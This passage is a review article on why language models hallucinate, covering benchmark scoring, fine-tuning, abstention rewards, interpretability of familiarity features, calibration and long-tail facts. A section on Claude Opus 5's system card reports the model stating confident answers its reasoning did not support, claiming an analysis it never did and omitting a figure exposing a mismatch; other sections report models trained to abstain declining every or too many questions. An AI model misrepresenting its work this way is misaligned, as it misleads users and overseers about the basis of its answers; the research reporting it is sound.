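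The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points to a more serious problem, that a model may not recognize an unfamiliar question. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says "he is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When the riddle is changed so that the mother dies, models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother, because they have seen the original so often. A penalty for errors discourages only the ones that the model has some reason to doubt.

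The same article raises the question of why companies would adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' faults. One of its readers complained that the paper blames the evaluations for a failure of the technology. The complaint is partly fair, since developers choose which scores to pursue.

Developers don't train models only to climb leaderboards, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence decisions throughout development, including the choice of data and algorithms. That is plausible, but the influence seems to have limits. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half of SimpleQA's questions, even though nearly all the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining at the time.

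The incentive to guess may matter more in training than on leaderboards. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search, points out that the standard reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives a model no incentive to abstain. Training with that reward encourages guessing even if nobody publishes a benchmark score.

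Another objection is that people don't want a model that often declines to answer. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who said of GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52% abstention rate that "Nobody would use something that did that". That rate was measured on SimpleQA, whose questions are harder than everyday ones, so it exaggerates the problem. Still, a developer that makes a model more cautious risks annoying users who would have been content with a good guess.

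Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. First, people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be to answer, so even a model that follows stated confidence targets perfectly needs a sensible default. Second, a score based on right answers, wrong answers and abstentions does not measure how harmful an error is or whether the model hedged.

### Have benchmarks changed?

Penalties for wrong answers have spread among tests of factual knowledge, but mainstream benchmarks show little sign of them. AA-Omniscience, which uses a net score, appeared two months after the 2025 paper, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the same measure. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy, but it still rewards guessing whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which is too low a threshold for many uses.

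The *Nature* paper, published in April 2026, still describes the vast majority of popular evaluations as binary. It also notes that people often use accuracy as SimpleQA's headline figure, although its creators did not intend this. Researchers have run some mainstream benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with stated targets in their own experiments, but this doesn't change the scores most people use to compare models.

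### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not hold

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that as a model learns such facts, it starts to give wrong answers to some questions it used to get right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, describes the increase in errors as possibly linear.

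Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. They first asked each model every question many times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right under every prompt and as unknown if it was never right. Then they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set. The detailed results are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters; two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters behaved similarly.

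Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first one or two epochs (passes through the training examples), as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

They found two ways to prevent most of it:

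- **Freezing part of the network.** If training changed only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts was 93%. This suits a developer who wants to change how a model responds without teaching it anything new.
- **Self-distillation.** The researchers saved a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts. They then trained the model on all the facts, with an added penalty when its token probabilities moved away from the copy's. Held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

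The effect was smaller with realistic training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above its starting level.

To find out why learning new facts lowers accuracy on old ones, researchers taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. A million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the same number about places with codes lowered it by no more than 4. This suggests that the cause was not a lack of room in the model, which should have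 lowered accuracy substantially in both cases.

The likeliest explanation is interference. The network represents Bergadena in much the same way as Milan, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also nudges Milan toward Greece. In the researchers' simplified model of memory, the chance of forgetting a fact rises as this quantity falls:

*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*))

Here *m* is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, and *d* is the number of dimensions the network uses to represent a place. *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. Codes overlap little with real cities, so *S* stays small even with a million codes. When the researchers replaced parts of the invented names with pieces of code, forgetting of real places rose with the overlap, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as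 the names became more realistic.

An older explanation, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute partly to the researcher John Schulman, is that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. Every fine-tuning example contains an answer, so a model trained on answers it doesn't know may learn to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with this, because the random codes were just as unfamiliar as the invented names and did little harm. But they measured whether models forgot known facts, not whether models became more willing to guess about unknown ones. The older explanation of why models guess could therefore still be right, even though interference explains how fine-tuning makes them forget.

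### Do people reward confident answers?

Post-training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't easily check a fact, a definite answer may look more helpful to them than an admission of ignorance, and the assistant would then learn to sound sure.

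*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, warns that training on human feedback may favor coherence and confidence over factual accuracy. This is plausible, but the survey offers no experiment of its own measuring the effect. GPT-4's loss of calibration during post-training is consistent with the warning, though other parts of post-training could have caused it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, so it could increase or reduce hallucination overall.

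### What training a model to abstain achieves

The obvious way to make a model abstain is to reward abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", Qwen-3-4B-Instruct abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It answered about 49% of the questions correctly, and the researchers found that higher rewards for abstaining generally reduced accuracy.

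The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct abstain on every question. With a penalty for abstaining, it had been right on only 49% of questions. If a model is right about half the time and can't tell which half, and a wrong answer lowers the reward as much as a right one raises it, guessing earns about zero on average, while abstaining always earns 0.3. Abstaining on everything may therefore have been a sensible response to the reward.

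Reinforcement learning alone did not reduce hallucination on open-ended questions. The model hardly ever said "I don't know" at the start, so there were almost no abstentions to reward.

Other researchers have tried to set the reward more carefully. *TruthRL* (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that methods like this reduce hallucinations but also lower accuracy and still make models decline too many questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question. Abstaining earns about 0.3 if the model had a 70% chance of answering correctly before this training, and about 0.8 if it had a 20% chance. The model therefore gains by answering when it is more likely than not to be right. A further adjustment during training corrects the model if it starts to abstain too much or too little.

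All these methods give a model one fixed level of caution. Kalai and colleagues wanted a model that could follow whatever confidence target the user states. An early attempt, called Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed, with the model making about as many errors at every target. A team led by the Chinese company ByteDance found out why and got the idea to work (He, He and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*).

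The fault was in GRPO, a common training method that generates a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are wrong and four are abstentions, which score 0. At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer scores −1, so the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each abstention ends up with +1 and each wrong answer with −1. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9, but the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1 and the larger penalty makes no difference. It has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

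He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, but questions with high targets then began to dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. To counter this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)^*b* and raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1. This shrinks the largest penalties without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

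The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and general knowledge questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a fixed penalty, or by the earlier method, hardly changed. The new model largely kept its general abilities.

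The model still missed the highest target, getting 81% of its answers right when the prompt asked for 90%. Becoming more reliable also meant giving fewer right answers. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 55 right and 26 wrong answers per hundred questions at the lowest target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the highest, so the model lost nearly one right answer for every wrong one it avoided.

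Leading commercial models show the same trade-off. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% shows that a developer can make a capable model decline most of the questions it would get wrong, although it doesn't show how Google did this. Argon was also less accurate than an earlier Gemini model. Anthropic's models show the opposite tendency. When Claude Fable 5 came out, it led AA-Omniscience's overall ranking but, according to *Behold Mythos!*, had only the 15th-lowest hallucination rate.

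Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 57 per hundred questions, slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, so the added correct and wrong answers must have roughly canceled out. The change would raise the model's score on a test of plain accuracy but clearly lower it on one that took off three points for each wrong answer.

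## Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model can decline the questions it would otherwise guess at only if its internal state differs between recalling a fact and guessing. Researchers have found several such differences, which predict errors much better than chance, though none identifies every false answer. A model also sometimes answers without qualification even when its thinking contains doubt.

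### How a model looks up a fact

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba). Components called attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's.

Suppose someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays. In the early layers, attention heads combine the parts of the name in the state of its last token. Heads in later layers extract the relevant attribute, basketball, from that state and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next token. Researchers had traced this process in other models, and *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar one in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

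The states are hard to read directly because each number in them contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a state as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses one with 32,768 features and describes each state with 50 of them. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. They can test the label by strengthening or removing the feature in the state and seeing how the model's answer changes.

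### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that were active almost exclusively on one group. The best ones, in the middle layers, separated known from unknown subjects in all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter version, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

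Changing these features changed whether the model declined to answer. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, boosting the "unknown" feature made the post-trained model decline almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Boosting the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Boosting the "known" feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had earlier declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

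The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with the lookup. When Ferrando and colleagues boosted it, the later attention heads attended less to the name, even when the name was well known.

The researchers found these features with an autoencoder trained on the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the post-trained model. This suggests that pretraining produces a signal of familiarity, which post-training connects to refusal. However, the added features were about twice as large as the state they changed, so the experiment shows that they can control refusals but doesn't establish that they normally do so alone.

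### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked it about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognize. The model produced "Pickleball" when it continued a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, as a base model would, but when it answered as an assistant, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

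The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a person and an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

Interventions mostly supported this account. Boosting the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

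The same mechanism can explain a false answer about a familiar person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who coauthored the study.

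In this case the model recognized the name but did not have the fact. A check based on familiarity will fail in this way whenever a name appeared often in the model's training data but the model has not learned, or cannot recall, the fact someone asks for.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The method also traces features in a simplified copy of the model, so they have to check each finding on the original. Some checks failed. For example, boosting the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although a similar change had made Gemma decline a question about a famous player.

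### Models that answer by default

Kazei's study, published in November 2026, found a different default in Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 of 784 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All 147 declined questions were about events after its training text ended, and nearly all the questions about such events name a year. The model never declined questions about older but obscure facts, and it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner for the 1968 Oscars ceremony. This model seems to answer by default, and a recent date seems to trigger refusals.

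One feature in Qwen3 raises the probability of the word "As", which opens its usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The feature was active on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers. In a test, boosting it made all 30 wrong responses begin with a refusal word, but only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal state, had the same result.

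Pushing the state away from refusal turned most refusals into false answers, but nearly all correct answers stayed correct. So this part of the state controls how a response begins, and what follows depends partly on whether the model has the fact.

Kazei then searched all 32,768 features for one that marks false answers and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers had to do with topic, phrasing and format. Kazei concludes that the model produces a false answer when it tries to answer as it normally does but lacks the fact. A feature for false answers could still exist, because the search covered one dictionary at one layer of one small model, and that dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the states.

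Anthropic's account doesn't require a feature for false answers either, since it explains them by a failure to decline. The two studies disagree about whether models answer or decline by default, which appears to vary between models. Of the questions about recent events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%, Qwen3-1.7B about a third, and Gemma 2 2B a share in between. All three had almost the same overall accuracy, 30 to 32%.

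Kazei attributes such differences to post-training. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 or Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote a report on Gemma 2 saying that the model's training data included refusals meant to reduce hallucination, so the contrast with Gemma is less clear.

### Why a signal can be too weak to stop an answer

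Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how the parts of a model combine to produce a decision to answer. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, just before each response, they took the model's score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive result meant the model leaned toward answering, and the sign of the result correctly predicted what the model did 97.6% of the time.

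The score is a sum, so the researchers could measure how much each part of the network contributed to it. A median of about 5% of the parts had a consistent causal effect. The parts that favored answering mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

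Adding the contributions together lost some of the useful information. Decisions about whether to answer or abstain were correct 12.2 percentage points more often when they were based on a small classifier trained on the separate contributions than when they were based on the model's own score. However, the unanswerable questions in this study either had no definite answer or came with a document that lacked the necessary information. Those conditions may be easier for a model to detect than a gap in its memory.

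### Calibration is not enough

GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after post-training, and Yona and colleagues cite later studies in which post-training also made models overconfident. A likely reason is that post-training concentrates probability on one preferred response. If a base model gives two dates probabilities of 60% and 40%, post-training might raise the first to 95% without any new evidence that it is right.

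Calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. Choosing well requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

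One way to get such a score is to ask the same question several times. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over the groups. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday form three groups, each with a share of one third, so *H* is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the highest possible value for three answers. If the model had answered "15 June", "June 15" and "the 15th of June", the answers would form one group and *H* would be 0. If eight of ten answers gave one date and two gave another, *H* would be about 0.72.

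The table compares this method with signals read from inside a model. Yona and colleagues collected the first three results from other studies.

| Signal and year | Models | What it separates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 2024 | 30 combinations of a model and a task | Right and wrong answers | 0.79 on average |
| Confidence scores, 2025 | GPT-4 on medical questions | Right and wrong answers | 0.79 at best |
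| Confidence scores, 2025 | GPT-4o mini on biographies | Right and wrong answers | 0.68–0.72 |
| A feature for "unknown", 2024 (Ferrando and colleagues) | Gemma 2B | Right and wrong answers | 0.73 |
| Leaning toward answering, 2026 (Nguyen and colleagues) | Ten models | Answerable and unanswerable questions | 0.81 on average |
| Classifier on internal states, 2026 (Kazei) | Qwen3-1.7B | Refusals and wrong answers | 0.94 |

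The highest figure is for predicting whether the model will decline or give a wrong answer. Predicting whether its answer is right is a different task, for which Yona and colleagues put the usual range at 0.70 to 0.85. None of the results in the table comes from a leading model of late 2026.

### What imperfect discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. That share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95, which is higher than any result they found for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

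They argue that models have improved mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they don't know. Claude Opus 5, released two months after their paper, fits this pattern. On the public questions from AA-Omniscience, Anthropic found that it had 11% higher accuracy than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also a 6% higher rate of wrong answers.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a possible exception, with 50% right and 8% wrong answers on the original version of AA-Omniscience. If it would have got 55% right when forced to answer everything, then abstaining lost it about 5 right answers per hundred questions and prevented up to 37 wrong ones. That would be an impressive ability to tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong. But if it would have got 65% right, abstaining lost it 15 right answers and prevented at most 27 wrong ones. Testing Argon without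 letting it abstain would show which estimate is closer.

### Do classifiers read the model or the question?

Researchers call a classifier trained on a model's internal states, like the one in *Inside-Out*, a probe. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early probe told true statements from false ones with 60 to 80% accuracy, but that such methods often do worse on subjects they were not trained on. The paper compares 18 ways of checking claims without looking anything up, using three models and nine sets of claims. Methods that used internal states often did better than those that used only the probabilities of output tokens. The paper's own method, which combines scores from the middle third of the layers, had the best average result.

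A probe can score well without detecting anything about a model's knowledge. If a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about 2025, a classifier that uses only the year will predict many of the errors. To account for this, Kazei compared each probe with classifiers given only the question's text and basic information about it, such as its subject and expected difficulty. The internal state of Qwen3-1.7B added only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in predicting which of its answers were right, a difference within the normal variation between test runs.

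Llama 3.2 3B gave a much stronger result. On PopQA, a set of questions about popular and obscure subjects, its internal state added about 25 points, compared with 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei applied the same probe, without retraining, to a different set of questions. So some models' internal states contain a usable signal of whether they will answer correctly, and the strength of that signal does not depend simply on the model's size. Kazei again suspects that post-training explains the difference, but comparing finished models can't separate its effect from other differences between them.

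### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest signal is a model's stated confidence. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew particular players, films and other subjects. It leaned toward "yes" even for subjects where it had got every fact wrong.

Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, recent events, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. In a separate message, they asked each model for its confidence from 0 to 100. Their overall score combines how often a model declines to answer, how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although the models were nearly perfect at finding information that was in a document.

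Models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy did not reliably hold back more often, so a developer can't assume that improving that match will make a model hold back more. But 14 models are too few to rule out a connection. The test excluded any response for which the provider reported thinking. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which models that think before answering expressed their confidence much better than other models, even though thinking can increase hallucination.

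*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Some studies it cites find behavior resembling metacognition in language models, while others conclude that models are still far from judging their own confidence well. Differences in the tests may explain part of this disagreement, because confidence can separate right from wrong answers more easily on some tasks than on others. Some researchers correct for this by dividing a measure of this separation by a measure of ability at the task.

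### When the answer leaves out the doubt

A model's thinking may contain doubt that its final answer omits. Anthropic reported this in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. An automated system built on Opus 4.8 summarized about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training and looked for unusual behavior. Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the notable findings.

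The clearest problem was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its thinking did not support. One puzzle involved folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its thinking, the model guessed that the answer to this familiar kind of puzzle was usually B and wrote "I'll go with B". It then wrote to the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent, although it had not done that analysis.

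Anthropic calls the number of such cases "surprising" but gives no rate. Separately, it monitored the model's use inside the company and found that answers misrepresented the calculation behind them at a rate of less than 0.01%. In one example, the model calculated 3,300, found that this was not among the options, chose 3,600, and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

Most of the overconfident answers in training were about mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about recalling facts. A more relevant part of the system card describes a tool that translates internal states into short descriptions. Anthropic applied it to transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of Opus 5, and repeatedly found that when the model invented facts, its internal state represented them as fabricated.

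This is evidence against extending Kazei's negative result from a small model to a large one. But the transcripts were not a random sample, and tool-generated descriptions can be wrong. The finding doesn't show how often Opus 5 has such a signal when it gives a false answer.

### Expressing doubt instead of declining

Yona and colleagues argue that a model should be able to offer an uncertain answer as a guess, rather than having to state it as fact or decline to answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, so about 60 are right. If it declines to give any of them, it withholds about 60 right answers. If it states them all as fact, the reader gets about 40 confident errors. If it presents each as a guess, the reader still gets the right answers, along with a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong.

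Some researchers want models to express faithful uncertainty, meaning that a model's wording should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. For example, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably repeat the answer. They consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the necessary information is inside the model, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the outside world.

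A warning on every answer would not help, because readers could not tell which answers to check. Training a model to express doubt selectively is difficult. A training example that expresses doubt about a fact is misleading if the model has already learned that fact. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name looks rare, instead of using its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues found that leading models usually sounded confident even when their repeated answers conflicted.

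Some people may prefer decisive answers, and constant qualifications are tiresome to read. Yona and colleagues reply that a model could mark only the doubtful part, such as one date in a long answer. Hedging might also become less necessary if better probes can eventually separate true answers from false ones. Evidence that models sometimes encode correct answers they never produce gives this some support, but Yona and colleagues doubt that a signal of truth exists for every obscure fact.

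Errors that a model makes every time are a harder problem. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays would call for a hedge. But if a model had learned a wrong date from its training text and always repeated it, its semantic entropy would be 0 and faithful wording would give the date without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", but still count them as hallucinations and say that only better knowledge can fix them. The metacognition survey by Liu and colleagues cites research that found high-certainty hallucinations consistently across models and tasks.

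Consistency can also overstate accuracy. If post-training leads a model to repeat an answer 95% of the time when such answers are right only 70% of the time, even an accurate report of its internal confidence will mislead the reader. Yona and colleagues recognize that post-training damages this signal and list preserving it as an open problem. Until someone solves it, wording that matches the model's internal confidence will give readers a useful measure of how stable an answer is, which can differ from how likely it is to be true.

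The proposal would help most in cases like the cube puzzle, where the model had already written down its doubt. It is less clear whether it would have helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy. The features for a known name were weaker for Karpathy than for Michael Jordan, so the model may have contained some sign of doubt that it could have expressed. Asking it for a Karpathy paper several times would show whether it kept naming the same wrong one.

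## Which facts do models most often get wrong?

Models most often get a fact wrong when little of their training text states it. Researchers call these long-tail facts, because a few subjects attract most of the attention and a long tail of others attracts very little. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 established the link between rarity and error, each using a different measure of rarity.

### Rarity in older models

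In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a set of trivia questions. The model was more accurate when more of its training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

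Questions about obscure facts might be harder for some other reason, so the researchers made two further checks. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a new model after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. The new model did much worse than one trained on the full text on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but both did badly on questions that originally had only a few.

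*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views instead, which don't require access to the training text. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions built from templates for 16 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. Two much smaller models scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000, so a larger model seemed to help little with rare facts.

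In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. They measured popularity by votes or views where they could, and otherwise by the number of facts or works on record. In the film database IMDb, 767 titles form the most popular group (the head), 4,113 the middle group, and about 7.5 million the tail. They instructed models to answer "unsure" when not confident. The table shows results as a share of all questions.

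| Model and group | Correct | Wrong | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4, middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, middle | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 both gave fewer correct answers about rarer subjects, but only Llama 2 gave more wrong ones. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more often. When it did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time about the rarest subjects and 37% of the time about the most common ones.

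An average over all three groups can mislead. GPT-4 answered 41.7% of the film questions correctly, which is a fair estimate of its accuracy if people ask about films roughly in proportion to their popularity. But its accuracy on a title picked at random from IMDb would be close to the tail figure of 10.9%. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue more generally in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation methods obscure how models perform on rare facts.

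### Three meanings of "rare"

A fact can count as rare because its subject seldom appears in text, because the fact itself seldom does, or because people seldom look the subject up. These usually occur together, but not always. Tom Cruise appears in a lot of text and many people look him up, but only a small part of that text names his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Judged by page views, "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is about a very popular subject and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is about an obscure one, although the same sentences answer both questions.

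How often the training text states a fact seems to matter most to whether a model gets it right. Kandpal and colleagues found that models also answered more accurately when more documents mentioned a question's subject, but only because famous subjects tend to have more of their facts written down. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the subject's fame made no difference.

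Their count of relevant documents is only an approximation. When they checked one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. So of ten documents counted as relevant, only about three may state the fact.

This helps explain why models can get facts about famous subjects wrong. GPT-4 correctly answered only 46% of the most popular tenth of the head questions in *Head-to-Tail*, since a well-known subject has many little-known attributes. The popularity of the attribute had no consistent effect. GPT-4 did better on common kinds of attribute than on rare ones (43% against 37%), but ChatGPT did slightly worse (19% against 22%).

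### How far the gap has closed

Current models know far more rare facts than earlier ones did. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard. The questions cover facts on which sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. A response failed if it gave neither date or included some other date. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 failed on only 2 to 3% of the questions.

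Size made a large difference here, unlike in PopQA. In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts, about a million times the size of a trillion-parameter model. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic, although nobody has repeated the original test on these models.

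The 2 to 3% figure understates how hard rare facts are. Each question has two acceptable answers, and Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both. Poor-quality pages can also be about people as famous as Mother Teresa. The best model gave both answers to only 52% of the questions, but this is a poor measure of error because giving only the right birthday is not an error.

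Rarity still mattered in this test. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in their own web collection supported each answer. When the count for the more common answer was one standard deviation higher, the failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower.

WikiProfile, the test by Calderon and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because each question has one answer. Multiplying their figures for storage and recall gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro knew, meaning that it could answer all four questions about them:

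- Without thinking, it knew about 84% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 60% from the least-viewed fifth.
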